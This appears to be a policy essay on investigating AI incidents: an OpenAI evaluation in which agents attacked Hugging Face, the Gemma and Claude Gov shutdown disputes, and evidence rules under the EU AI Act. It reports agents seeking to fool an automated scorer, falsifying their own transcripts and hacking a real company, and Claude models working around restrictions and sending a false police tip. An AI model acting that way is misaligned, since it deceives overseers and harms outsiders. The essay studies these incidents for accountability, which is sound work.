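The agreement set seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers could describe the scope and terms freely, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI also limited them to thirty quotations from the agents' written reasoning. The reviewers say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

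Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had told the public that the models were after the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

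The findings improved greatly as OpenAI shared more data. The reviewers started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some were duplicates of transcripts the reviewers already had, and the combined set covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The reviewers discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only after they had this larger set.

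At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained an entry that did not match what the computer had done. For example, a transcript might show an agent running one command when a hidden program had supplied the result. The examples were small and obvious tests, and the agents wrote about fooling the scorer, not people, but the reviewers could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These two findings are hard to reconcile without more detail, though they may concern different logs or attempts.

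The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system running the board. The reviewers think agents are unlikely to have altered the messages but cannot rule it out. A crashed car's computer may lose data, but it has no task that rewards falsifying it, as an agent that can change its own records might. Developers should therefore keep a second log where the agents cannot reach it.

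The reviewers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, because there was too much material for people to read in six days. They report that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and might have misled them without their noticing. A model from another developer could have checked a sample. OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on its own machines to avoid sending secrets to a competitor.

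This was much more access than outsiders usually get, and OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back when their data was incomplete. But the review did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread or whether the company had investigated it properly. The chosen period also ended before OpenAI wiped any machines on 20 July, so the reviewers could not say whether the company had lost evidence.

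Another drawback of voluntary access is that it can influence what reviewers write. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their judgments while editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Reviewers with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

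### The states' preservation notice

On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and the attorneys general of 14 other states sent OpenAI a preservation notice (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to keep everything related to the intrusion, its discovery and the prototype, as well as records of earlier incidents and of employees' concerns about testing. They warned that if OpenAI did not act immediately and the matter went to court, it could face sanctions for spoliation, the destruction or loss of evidence.

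The notice came two weeks after OpenAI had started wiping machines, too late to protect any evidence already lost. But the late notice would not necessarily excuse any loss, because OpenAI had reason to expect a claim once it learned, on 20 July, that its models had probably broken into another company.

The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop testing whether its models could carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run such tests safely. OpenAI had already disabled ExploitGym. A temporary halt was reasonable after a failure of this size, but under a permanent one developers would know less about what their public models can do. Investigators may also need to repeat parts of the test to learn why the agents behaved as they did.

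The Alabama Attorney General then issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, dated 20 August, under the state's consumer protection law. It requires OpenAI to produce documents and written answers by 14 September. If a requested document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. OpenAI must also report any new loss immediately, and someone at the company must swear that nobody has concealed or altered the records.

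These requirements could settle the question of the wiped machines if OpenAI treats the contents of a disk as documents, which the definition is broad enough to allow. But the technical instructions are for emails, spreadsheets, databases and presentations, with page images and numbered pages, and do not mention model weights or the software needed to run them. A company could follow them and still leave investigators without a model they can test. Future subpoenas should explicitly request a system snapshot and let the developer keep it in place under seal, since sending a dangerous model to a state office on a hard drive would create a new risk.

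Alabama also told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those people may be the best witnesses, but the request makes OpenAI list its internal critics. The attorneys general had demanded in their August letter that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. Alabama could protect these employees better by letting them contact its investigators directly.

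### The order to X over Grok

The European Commission acted earlier in a dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok's image tool to make sexualized pictures of real people, including minors. On 8 January, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The next day, X limited the tool on its network to paying users, and the following week it announced a block on edits that show real people in revealing clothes. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

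The Commission's order left X free to restrict the tool immediately, as long as it kept the records of how the tool had worked and what the company had known. This is a good model for other incidents, because a regulator can issue such an order before deciding whether anyone broke the law. The order also has more force than the American states' letter, which could only warn of consequences in a later lawsuit.

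The Commission had some advantages. It was already investigating X on other grounds, and anyone could see the pictures. In OpenAI's case, no regulator could have written to the right company before 21 July, although the states could have written the next day instead of waiting until August.

Even an order issued quickly may not preserve enough evidence, because "internal documents and data" may not include a working copy of the image tool with its earlier filters and instructions. Investigators would need that copy to test how easily the tool produced the pictures.

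### When safety filters block the investigators

Hugging Face had its own evidence, a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It first tried to sort through the log with leading commercial AI models, which Fortune (2026) reports included Anthropic's Opus. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

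Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The company completed in hours a reconstruction that it said would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It recommended that others choose and check such a model before they need it, but said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

METR and Redwood's reviewers encountered the same filters at OpenAI, which gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Hugging Face had no such arrangement in the first days. OpenAI later added it to a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models.

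Developers could approve security teams in advance for wider access, log how they use it, and keep staff available to approve urgent requests from others. Removing the filters for anyone who claims to be under attack would be foolish, since attackers would make the same claim. Such access matters most for small companies, which may not own the hardware to run a large model themselves. An openly published model is still a useful backup, especially when the developer granting access may be the source of the attack.

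### Anthropic's disclosure in October

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

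This was a broad precaution for incidents that Anthropic considered minor, but it was easy to reverse and put no evidence at risk. OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests in early July after blocking the flaw it knew about. A ban on live access protects outsiders even when the developer has not yet found every flaw.

Anthropic did worse at notifying those affected. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Their complaint is fair because a false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and Anthropic could not know from its own records what the police had done with it.

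OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about a day of its alarm, but it was slower to disclose earlier events. In late May, its agents had used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. OpenAI published the details three months later and does not say when it told the account holders.

Outsiders also need prompt notice so they can preserve their own evidence. A website's logs may record what a model did after it left the developer's systems, but many organizations delete them after a few weeks or months. A developer could send the site's owner the time of the visit, the IP address it came from and a copy of what the model submitted before it finishes investigating, and explain the cause later.

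## Gemma and the Pentagon's use of Claude: who may switch off a system others depend on

OpenAI could lock its prototype after the Hugging Face intrusion because no customer relied on it. When people rely on a system, stopping it can injure them. In *The Internet of Torts*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) examined this danger in connected cars, household devices and medical implants. She uses the term "remote interference" for a company's use of an over-the-air update to alter or deactivate a physical device.

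### Crootof's case against remote disabling

Crootof's main example is a device that lets a lender stop a leased car from starting. Lenders used to wait for two or more missed payments before repossessing a car, because sending someone to fetch it was expensive. With the device, they can disable the car within days of one missed payment. She cites press reports of parents who could not take a child to the emergency room, people stranded in dangerous neighbourhoods, and cars that stopped working while idling in an intersection.

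Crootof, in *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, describes several obstacles facing an injured customer who sues the company. The customer has usually accepted terms that allow the shutdown and limit the company's liability. Courts will not enforce a term that excuses a company from liability for physical injuries caused by consumer goods, but they usually uphold limits on liability for property damage. Even if a court rejects the term, the customer still has to show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the injury. If a lender disables a car in an intersection and another driver hits it, a court may treat the other driver as the cause and not hold the lender liable.

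Product liability law does not easily fill the gap, because it covers faulty design or manufacture and inadequate warnings, and a car that switches off on command may have none of these. Crootof, in *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, therefore suggests a new legal claim for a "service defect". Companies might also have to go through a public authority before disabling a device, especially if they let an algorithm make the decision. Where people depend on a device, she would give its maker a duty, like a doctor's or a lawyer's, to avoid foreseeable harm when it cuts off service and to act in the user's interests. Courts would weigh how foreseeable the injury was and how serious it was likely to be. For example, disabling a pacemaker would almost certainly hurt its user, whereas disabling a step counter would hurt almost nobody.

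Crootof accepts that remote control has benefits. In 2018, Tesla shortened the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet with an over-the-air update, and lenders who can disable a car may lend to people they would otherwise turn down. She objects that companies get these powers without a matching responsibility for injuries.

Many of her examples involve companies acting for money or to punish a customer. A developer responding to an incident has a better reason, but the shutdown still strands the person in the intersection. The reason should affect whether a developer may shut a system down, but even a developer with a good reason should consider the likely injuries when deciding how to do it.

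Her proposed duty of loyalty fits safety interventions less well. A carmaker that acts only in its customer's interests might not disable a feature that the owner likes but that endangers pedestrians. The duty would also stop companies from using a device's data to report certain crimes to the police. OpenAI's chatbot is not a household device, but the families in Tumbler Ridge are suing the company for not reporting what it had read.

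### The case for a duty to act

The lawyer Robert Peck raises almost the opposite worry in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (2022). Product liability has mostly depended on a product's condition when it left the factory, and manufacturers have not necessarily been responsible for later upgrades or unexpected problems. Peck argues that the maker of a connected product keeps control of it after the sale, since the maker can monitor it and change its software for years. He predicts that courts will eventually ask what the manufacturer knew or should have known, what it should have done, and when. By that standard, a company that sees a danger, has a repair ready and fails to send it could be liable to everyone hurt in the meantime.

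Both arguments depend on foreseeable harm, so a careful company can often satisfy both, even though together they seem to leave it open to a lawsuit whatever it does. Suppose a carmaker learns that a battery fault can start a fire during fast charging. Doing nothing would be careless, and so would immobilizing every car overnight. The carmaker could instead block fast charging and tell owners why, which would prevent the fires and still let people drive to a hospital.

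A duty to intervene can extend only as far as the company's control. Some manufacturers might respond by giving up remote access, so that nobody could blame them for not using it. This would be bad for products that need security repairs. A court could discourage it by asking whether a reasonable manufacturer would have kept a way to send those repairs.

### What Google could withdraw

Gemma is a family of language models whose weights Google publishes for developers to download and adapt. Google also offered Gemma on its own servers through AI Studio, a website where people can try its models.

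On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a letter to Google's chief executive in which she called an answer from the company's Gemma model defamatory. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model invented an accusation by a nonexistent state trooper, set during a 1998 campaign, and supplied bogus links, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. Hours after the letter, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) describes the company as vague about its reasons. Google said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, which it was not meant to answer.

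The removal took away the public's easiest way to ask Gemma such a question, but it did not change the model. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use Gemma through Google's API. They could then pass its answers on to the public in their own apps. People who had already downloaded the weights kept working copies, and Google could not stop those copies from generating the false story about Blackburn or similar ones about other people.

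As a first response, the removal was easy to carry out, easy to reverse and narrower than closing the API. If Google's explanation was right, it also took Gemma out of the place where people were most likely to mistake it for a reference work. But it did not fix the model. Google could have followed it with a warning to everyone building on Gemma and a corrected version that they could choose to install. The removal did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn, who still called the model's inventions "dangerous and deeply concerning" in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), which her office issued afterward.

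Investigators can test downloaded copies of Gemma themselves, because Google cannot withdraw them. Anyone with the right version can ask it about Blackburn a thousand times and count the false accusations, whereas researchers who want to know how often GPT-4o gave a harmful answer depend on OpenAI.

A business that ran Gemma on its own computers lost nothing that Friday. Holding a copy is a deployer's most reliable protection against a sudden shutdown, but the deployer must then learn of faults and fix them itself. The US military had a similar arrangement with Anthropic.

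### What the Pentagon feared

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department concerned officials' fear that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The dispute did not follow an incident, and officials did not claim that Anthropic had ever done this.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov is a set of models made for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude could do such work safely.

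The dispute became public in early 2026. On 27 February, after Anthropic had refused a final demand, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from sensitive government systems. He also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

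The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's case, which began with a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn statement on 17 March, he went further and called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

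Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who, speaking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or Claude's reliability. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

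### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic answered that once it had supplied the model to the Department or a contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. The company could not see what military users typed. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring tool could not block anything. Only the contract restricted the model's use for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

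A deployed version also stayed the same until the customer replaced it. Before each replacement, cloud providers and the Department tested the new model on tasks that imitated real use, and Anthropic did not supervise those tests.

The government submitted no evidence against this account and changed its argument. In a second statement, a week after his first, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown mid-operation and wrote only about the risk in new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern" and that the Department now feared Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model.

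This is a more realistic fear, since a developer decides how to train every new version, and a customer's tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But the Department could keep its tested version and refuse the new one. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, also pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed from them only in that it had asked questions and argued in public.

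A model can also fail its users when its developer has changed nothing. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for public health work. For someone who needs an answer immediately, a refusal can be as bad as a shutdown. But a customer can find refusals by testing the model before relying on it, which is not possible with a company's future decisions.

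The Department's original fear would have been reasonable for a model that Anthropic hosted itself. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the US government's orders.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before acting. She also found that the Department had ignored a requirement to consider "less intrusive measures". Officials had declared that none were available, but their records contained no discussion of any.

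The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Department, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation made under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

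On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas based the decision on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude and on the dispute over the military operation, rather than on a remote off switch. The restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Together with the dispute, they had left the Department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

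The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The majority decided that manipulating a product does not require bad motives or secrecy. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deceptive and deliberately subversive acts.

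The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and differences in wording don't explain that disagreement. Judge Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the appeals court saw a reaction to a refused contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

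Nobody disputes that the military may choose a supplier with no control over its operations. The September ruling matters more for its possible effect on other developers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that a company could now count as a security risk for openly enforcing the limits in its contract. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is fair. If developers can lose all their defence work for keeping any control over a model, they will have a reason to give up the controls they would need in an emergency.

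### What a deployer needs before a sudden stop

In this dispute, only the customer shut Claude off abruptly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately after Trump's announcement. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version and, on 2 March, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An organization should do this before it relies on a system.

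The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic told the appeals court that this period contradicted the ban on other contractors using Claude, and the long phase-out makes the alleged danger look less urgent. But it was a more careful way to replace a working system than switching it off over a weekend.

A hospital, an emergency call centre or an army needs to know that the model it is using is the one it tested. The developer can promise in the contract to keep the version fixed until the deployer accepts a replacement. Since a fixed version keeps its faults, the developer should have to report any serious ones it finds, and the deployer should have to respond by a set date. A deployer that declines a repair should record why and accept responsibility for the result.

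Like a robotaxi operator, the deployer needs a plan for a sudden stop, including a fallback that it has practised using. An earlier version of the same model may not be an adequate fallback, because it may have the same fault.

The two sides should also settle who can grant exceptions to Anthropic's limits. According to Michael, the company's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call to ask for one. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael saw it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. A phone call is a poor way to decide on an exception while people are under fire. It would be better to agree on the exceptions beforehand, name an official on each side who can be reached at any hour, and specify what happens if neither answers.

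The right amount of warning depends on why the developer wants to stop:

| Reason for stopping | Warning | What the developer may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retirement of the model, unpaid bills or another commercial dispute | Long enough to install and test a replacement | Leave the system running until the period ends |
| Disagreement over permitted uses | The same | Complain to the named official, go to court, or refuse to supply new versions |
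| A fault that harms the people the deployer serves | Hours or days, depending on the fallback | Restrict the faulty function first, then move users to the fallback |
| A malfunction that is seriously endangering outsiders | None, if waiting would add to the danger | Stop the system, save a snapshot and explain the decision the same day |

A developer can also suspend a deployer for the deployer's own misconduct, as OpenAI did with the toymaker FoloToy. If the deployer's customers depend on the product for their safety, they should get the warning period even if the deployer does not deserve it.

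### Could the developer still stop a dangerous system?

A good fallback makes it easier for a developer to stop a model, though developers may worry that such terms would restrict them. In an invented example, an emergency service handles 2,000 calls a day with a model that helps rank them by urgency. The developer discovers a fault that delays help in one call in 400, or five a day. Without a fallback, a sudden shutdown disrupts the call centre for two days and delays help in one call in 20, or 200 in total. The fault would take 40 days to do as much harm, so the developer should probably leave the model running while it works quickly on a repair. If the staff have practised working without the model and the disruption lasts only an hour, the shutdown causes about four delays, fewer than the fault causes in a day, so the developer can stop the model at once. A real developer could make the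 same comparison if the deployer told it how long switching to the fallback takes.

The comparison changes when the system endangers people outside the contract. The deployer may prefer to keep a useful system running even if it is attacking another company's computers. In that case, the deployer should not be able to veto a shutdown, and the developer should not have to give warning first.

Some developers would be tempted to call an ordinary dispute an emergency. The contract could require them to record their evidence at the time of the shutdown, submit to an independent review within days, and compensate the deployer if they had no reasonable grounds. A clause permitting shutdown for "serious danger to outsiders" would cover much of what an army does on purpose. For a military customer, the contract should define an emergency as a malfunction, in which the system does something its operators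 did not order. Disagreements about what they did order belong in court or in negotiations over the next contract.

None of these terms would prevent a developer from stopping a model it hosts in a real emergency. The developer loses that power when it hands over a working copy, as Google does with Gemma and Anthropic did with Claude Gov. If a copy of Claude malfunctioned on a classified network, Anthropic could not stop it and might never hear about the malfunction.

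In such an arrangement, the deployer has to be responsible for shutting the system down, and the developer can do little more than warn it. The contract should therefore require the deployer to report serious malfunctions to the developer, even if the reports have to omit secret details. The deployer should also authorize someone outside the unit using the system to order a shutdown, since a commander in the middle of an operation may be the person least willing to order one.

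## The EU rule on altering an AI system, and older rules on wreckage and repairs

The EU's AI Act deals with the conflict between acting quickly and preserving evidence in one sentence of Article 73, which covers reporting serious incidents. A developer investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect later study of the causes. The wording does not ban all repairs until someone has saved the evidence, though people often read it that way. Another article requires developers to act immediately against some dangers.

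### Who has to report, and what

Article 73 applies to providers, the Act's word for developers, that put high-risk AI systems on the EU market. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A system can also be high-risk because an outside body must assess it before sale as a product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it helps to keep such a product safe.

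AI built into cars is outside the reporting duty because EU vehicle law covers it separately, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The draft applies the duty to machinery, but the law has since changed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the machinery regulation alongside the laws on cars and aircraft. The Act also exempts systems used only for defence, and most testing before a system reaches the market.

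Article 73 would therefore have covered few of the incidents described so far. Autopilot, the robotaxis and Claude Gov all fall outside it. Discussing suicide or violence with ChatGPT does not make it a high-risk system, because the classification depends mainly on the developer's intended use.

An incident is "serious" if the system's behaviour leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In its draft, the Commission interprets indirect harm broadly, including, for example, a system that wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. But for fundamental rights, the draft would require a report only when the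 interference is significant and large-scale. Near misses are not reportable, because the harm must have happened.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, sets three time limits:

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" harming people's shared interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
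| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the developer must report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. Some reports go instead to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, whose enforcement role the 2026 amendments expanded, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) mentions recalls and sales bans among the possible measures. It also mentions fines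 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to report.

Deployers that identify a serious incident must tell the developer immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the developer doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the developer's duties. A guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), recommends checking the exceptions first. Makers of medical devices, and companies in sectors with equivalent reporting laws, report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and report other harm under their sector's rules.

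### Does it ban repairs?

Under Article 73(6), until the developer informs the authorities, it "shall not perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes of the incident. The ban applies to investigations. A summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) omits the word "investigation", so in its version the ban covers any alteration that could affect the evaluation. Latham & Watkins keep closer to the text and describe a ban on such changes during the investigation.

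The broader version has some basis in the Act. The same paragraph requires the developer to investigate without delay, and adds that this "shall include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". If corrective action is part of the investigation, a repair can count as an investigation that alters the system. In line with this reading, the Commission's draft lists alterations that may need notice, including software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, changes to log files, and switching off monitoring tools.

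Even on the broadest reading, the developer only has to inform the authorities before the repair, and an email sent a minute beforehand would be enough. The developer does not need their permission or a reply, and the sentence does not require it to save anything first.

The sentence's origin also favours the narrower reading. EU legislators took it almost word for word from the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which forbids investigations that alter the device "or a sample of the batch concerned" before the manufacturer has informed the authorities. An engineer who cuts open the only failed pacemaker may destroy the fault while looking for it, and a regulator who is told beforehand can ask for a different test. Under a separate rule in the medical regulation, manufacturers must normally report a safety repair before carrying it out, but can act first in an emergency. Legislators thus knew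 how to require advance notice of repairs when they wanted it. The AI Act has no emergency exception, which is a good reason not to apply its sentence about investigations to every repair.

Reading Article 73 as a ban would also make it conflict with Article 20. If a developer has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform its deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities. An accident alone doesn't trigger the duty to correct, because a system can meet every requirement and still be involved in a death. But when the duty does apply, a developer cannot leave a dangerous system running for a day while it makes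 copies. It can comply with both articles by stopping the danger, keeping the old version and writing to the authority within the same hour.

The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that deployers are already using. Musk's complaint that the word makes no sense for a remote repair would fail under this definition, because a recall doesn't require returning anything to the maker.

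Article 73(6) gives evidence little protection. After sending its notice, a developer could overwrite the faulty version, and the authority could object only if it read the notice in time. The restriction is also tied to the investigation that follows the report, so a literal reading would let a developer alter the system on the first day and report the death on the tenth. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the purpose of the rule, but the Commission could remove the doubt by asking developers to attach proof of a saved copy to their notice. The Act separately requires developers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would be too short for a case like Tumbler Ridge.

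### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed Article 20 and the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, while the site's *Article 20* gives the two later dates. The mismatch makes little practical difference, because Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying those systems do not apply yet. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore dates the reporting duty from December 2027 or August 2028 in its *Draft guidelines for public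 consultation on artificial intelligence*. A developer that hears of a death before then would still be wise to report it, since other safety laws may apply.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption could discourage good repairs, because a developer with an older system might choose a superficial fix to avoid bringing the whole system under the Act. The Commission could prevent this by declaring that a repair made only for safety does not count as a significant change.

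The incident guidance appears to be unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Interoperable Europe, an EU website, described guidance on serious incidents as work for 2026, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the July amendments. The draft's list of alterations that require notice ends with dots in brackets, and the paragraph before it cites the EU's market surveillance law by the wrong number. Developers can use the draft to see what the Commission was thinking, but they should not treat it as settled.

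### What general-purpose models must do instead

Article 55 already requires the companies behind models such as GPT and Claude to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The duty began in August 2025, and the amendments left it in place. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendments as a general pause. For models already on the market in August 2025, including GPT-4o, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

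The EU's code of practice gives the companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The Commission has also published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible.

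Herbosch and Bastians (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. They argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Because of the Act's exemption for testing, whether an incident is reportable depends partly on which model was involved. The law would be harder to apply if OpenAI's unreleased prototype had acted without the public model that also took part. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

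Article 55 has no rule about altering a model or its surroundings, so it did not require OpenAI to warn the AI Office before wiping its compromised machines. The companies with the most powerful models therefore have fewer duties to preserve evidence than the maker of a CV-sorting program will have.

### Aviation: photograph the wreck, then move it

US aviation law has had a fuller rule for decades. After a serious accident, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maintenance records until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them or releases them. Until the Board takes over, nobody may disturb the wreckage except as needed to rescue people, protect the wreckage from further damage, or protect the public from injury. Anyone who has to move it must first, if possible, sketch, photograph and take notes on its original position and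 condition.

The wreckage rule puts people's safety first but still protects the evidence. Rescuers can pull passengers from a burning plane without photographing it first, but once everyone is safe, they cannot move an engine just because it is blocking a road. The same order works for AI, with a system snapshot in place of the photographs. The AI Act would be much stronger if it required a snapshot before any change where possible, and otherwise as soon as the danger has passed.

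The comparison with aircraft wreckage is imperfect in two ways. An aircraft operator has to hand the wreck over to a public body, whereas an AI developer usually keeps the evidence itself, as Cruise did when the police let it take its car back. The wreck is also separate from the rest of the fleet, so airlines can repair every other aircraft of that type without touching it. With a hosted model, the copy involved in the accident may also be the one serving everyone else, in which case repairing it changes the evidence.

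Saving a copy of the system solves most of this problem, because investigators can keep one version unchanged while engineers repair the other. Copying software is also far easier than storing a wrecked airliner in a hangar. But the copy may miss things that exist only while the system is running, such as an agent's working memory or a connection to another company's service.

### Rule 407: repairs as proof of fault

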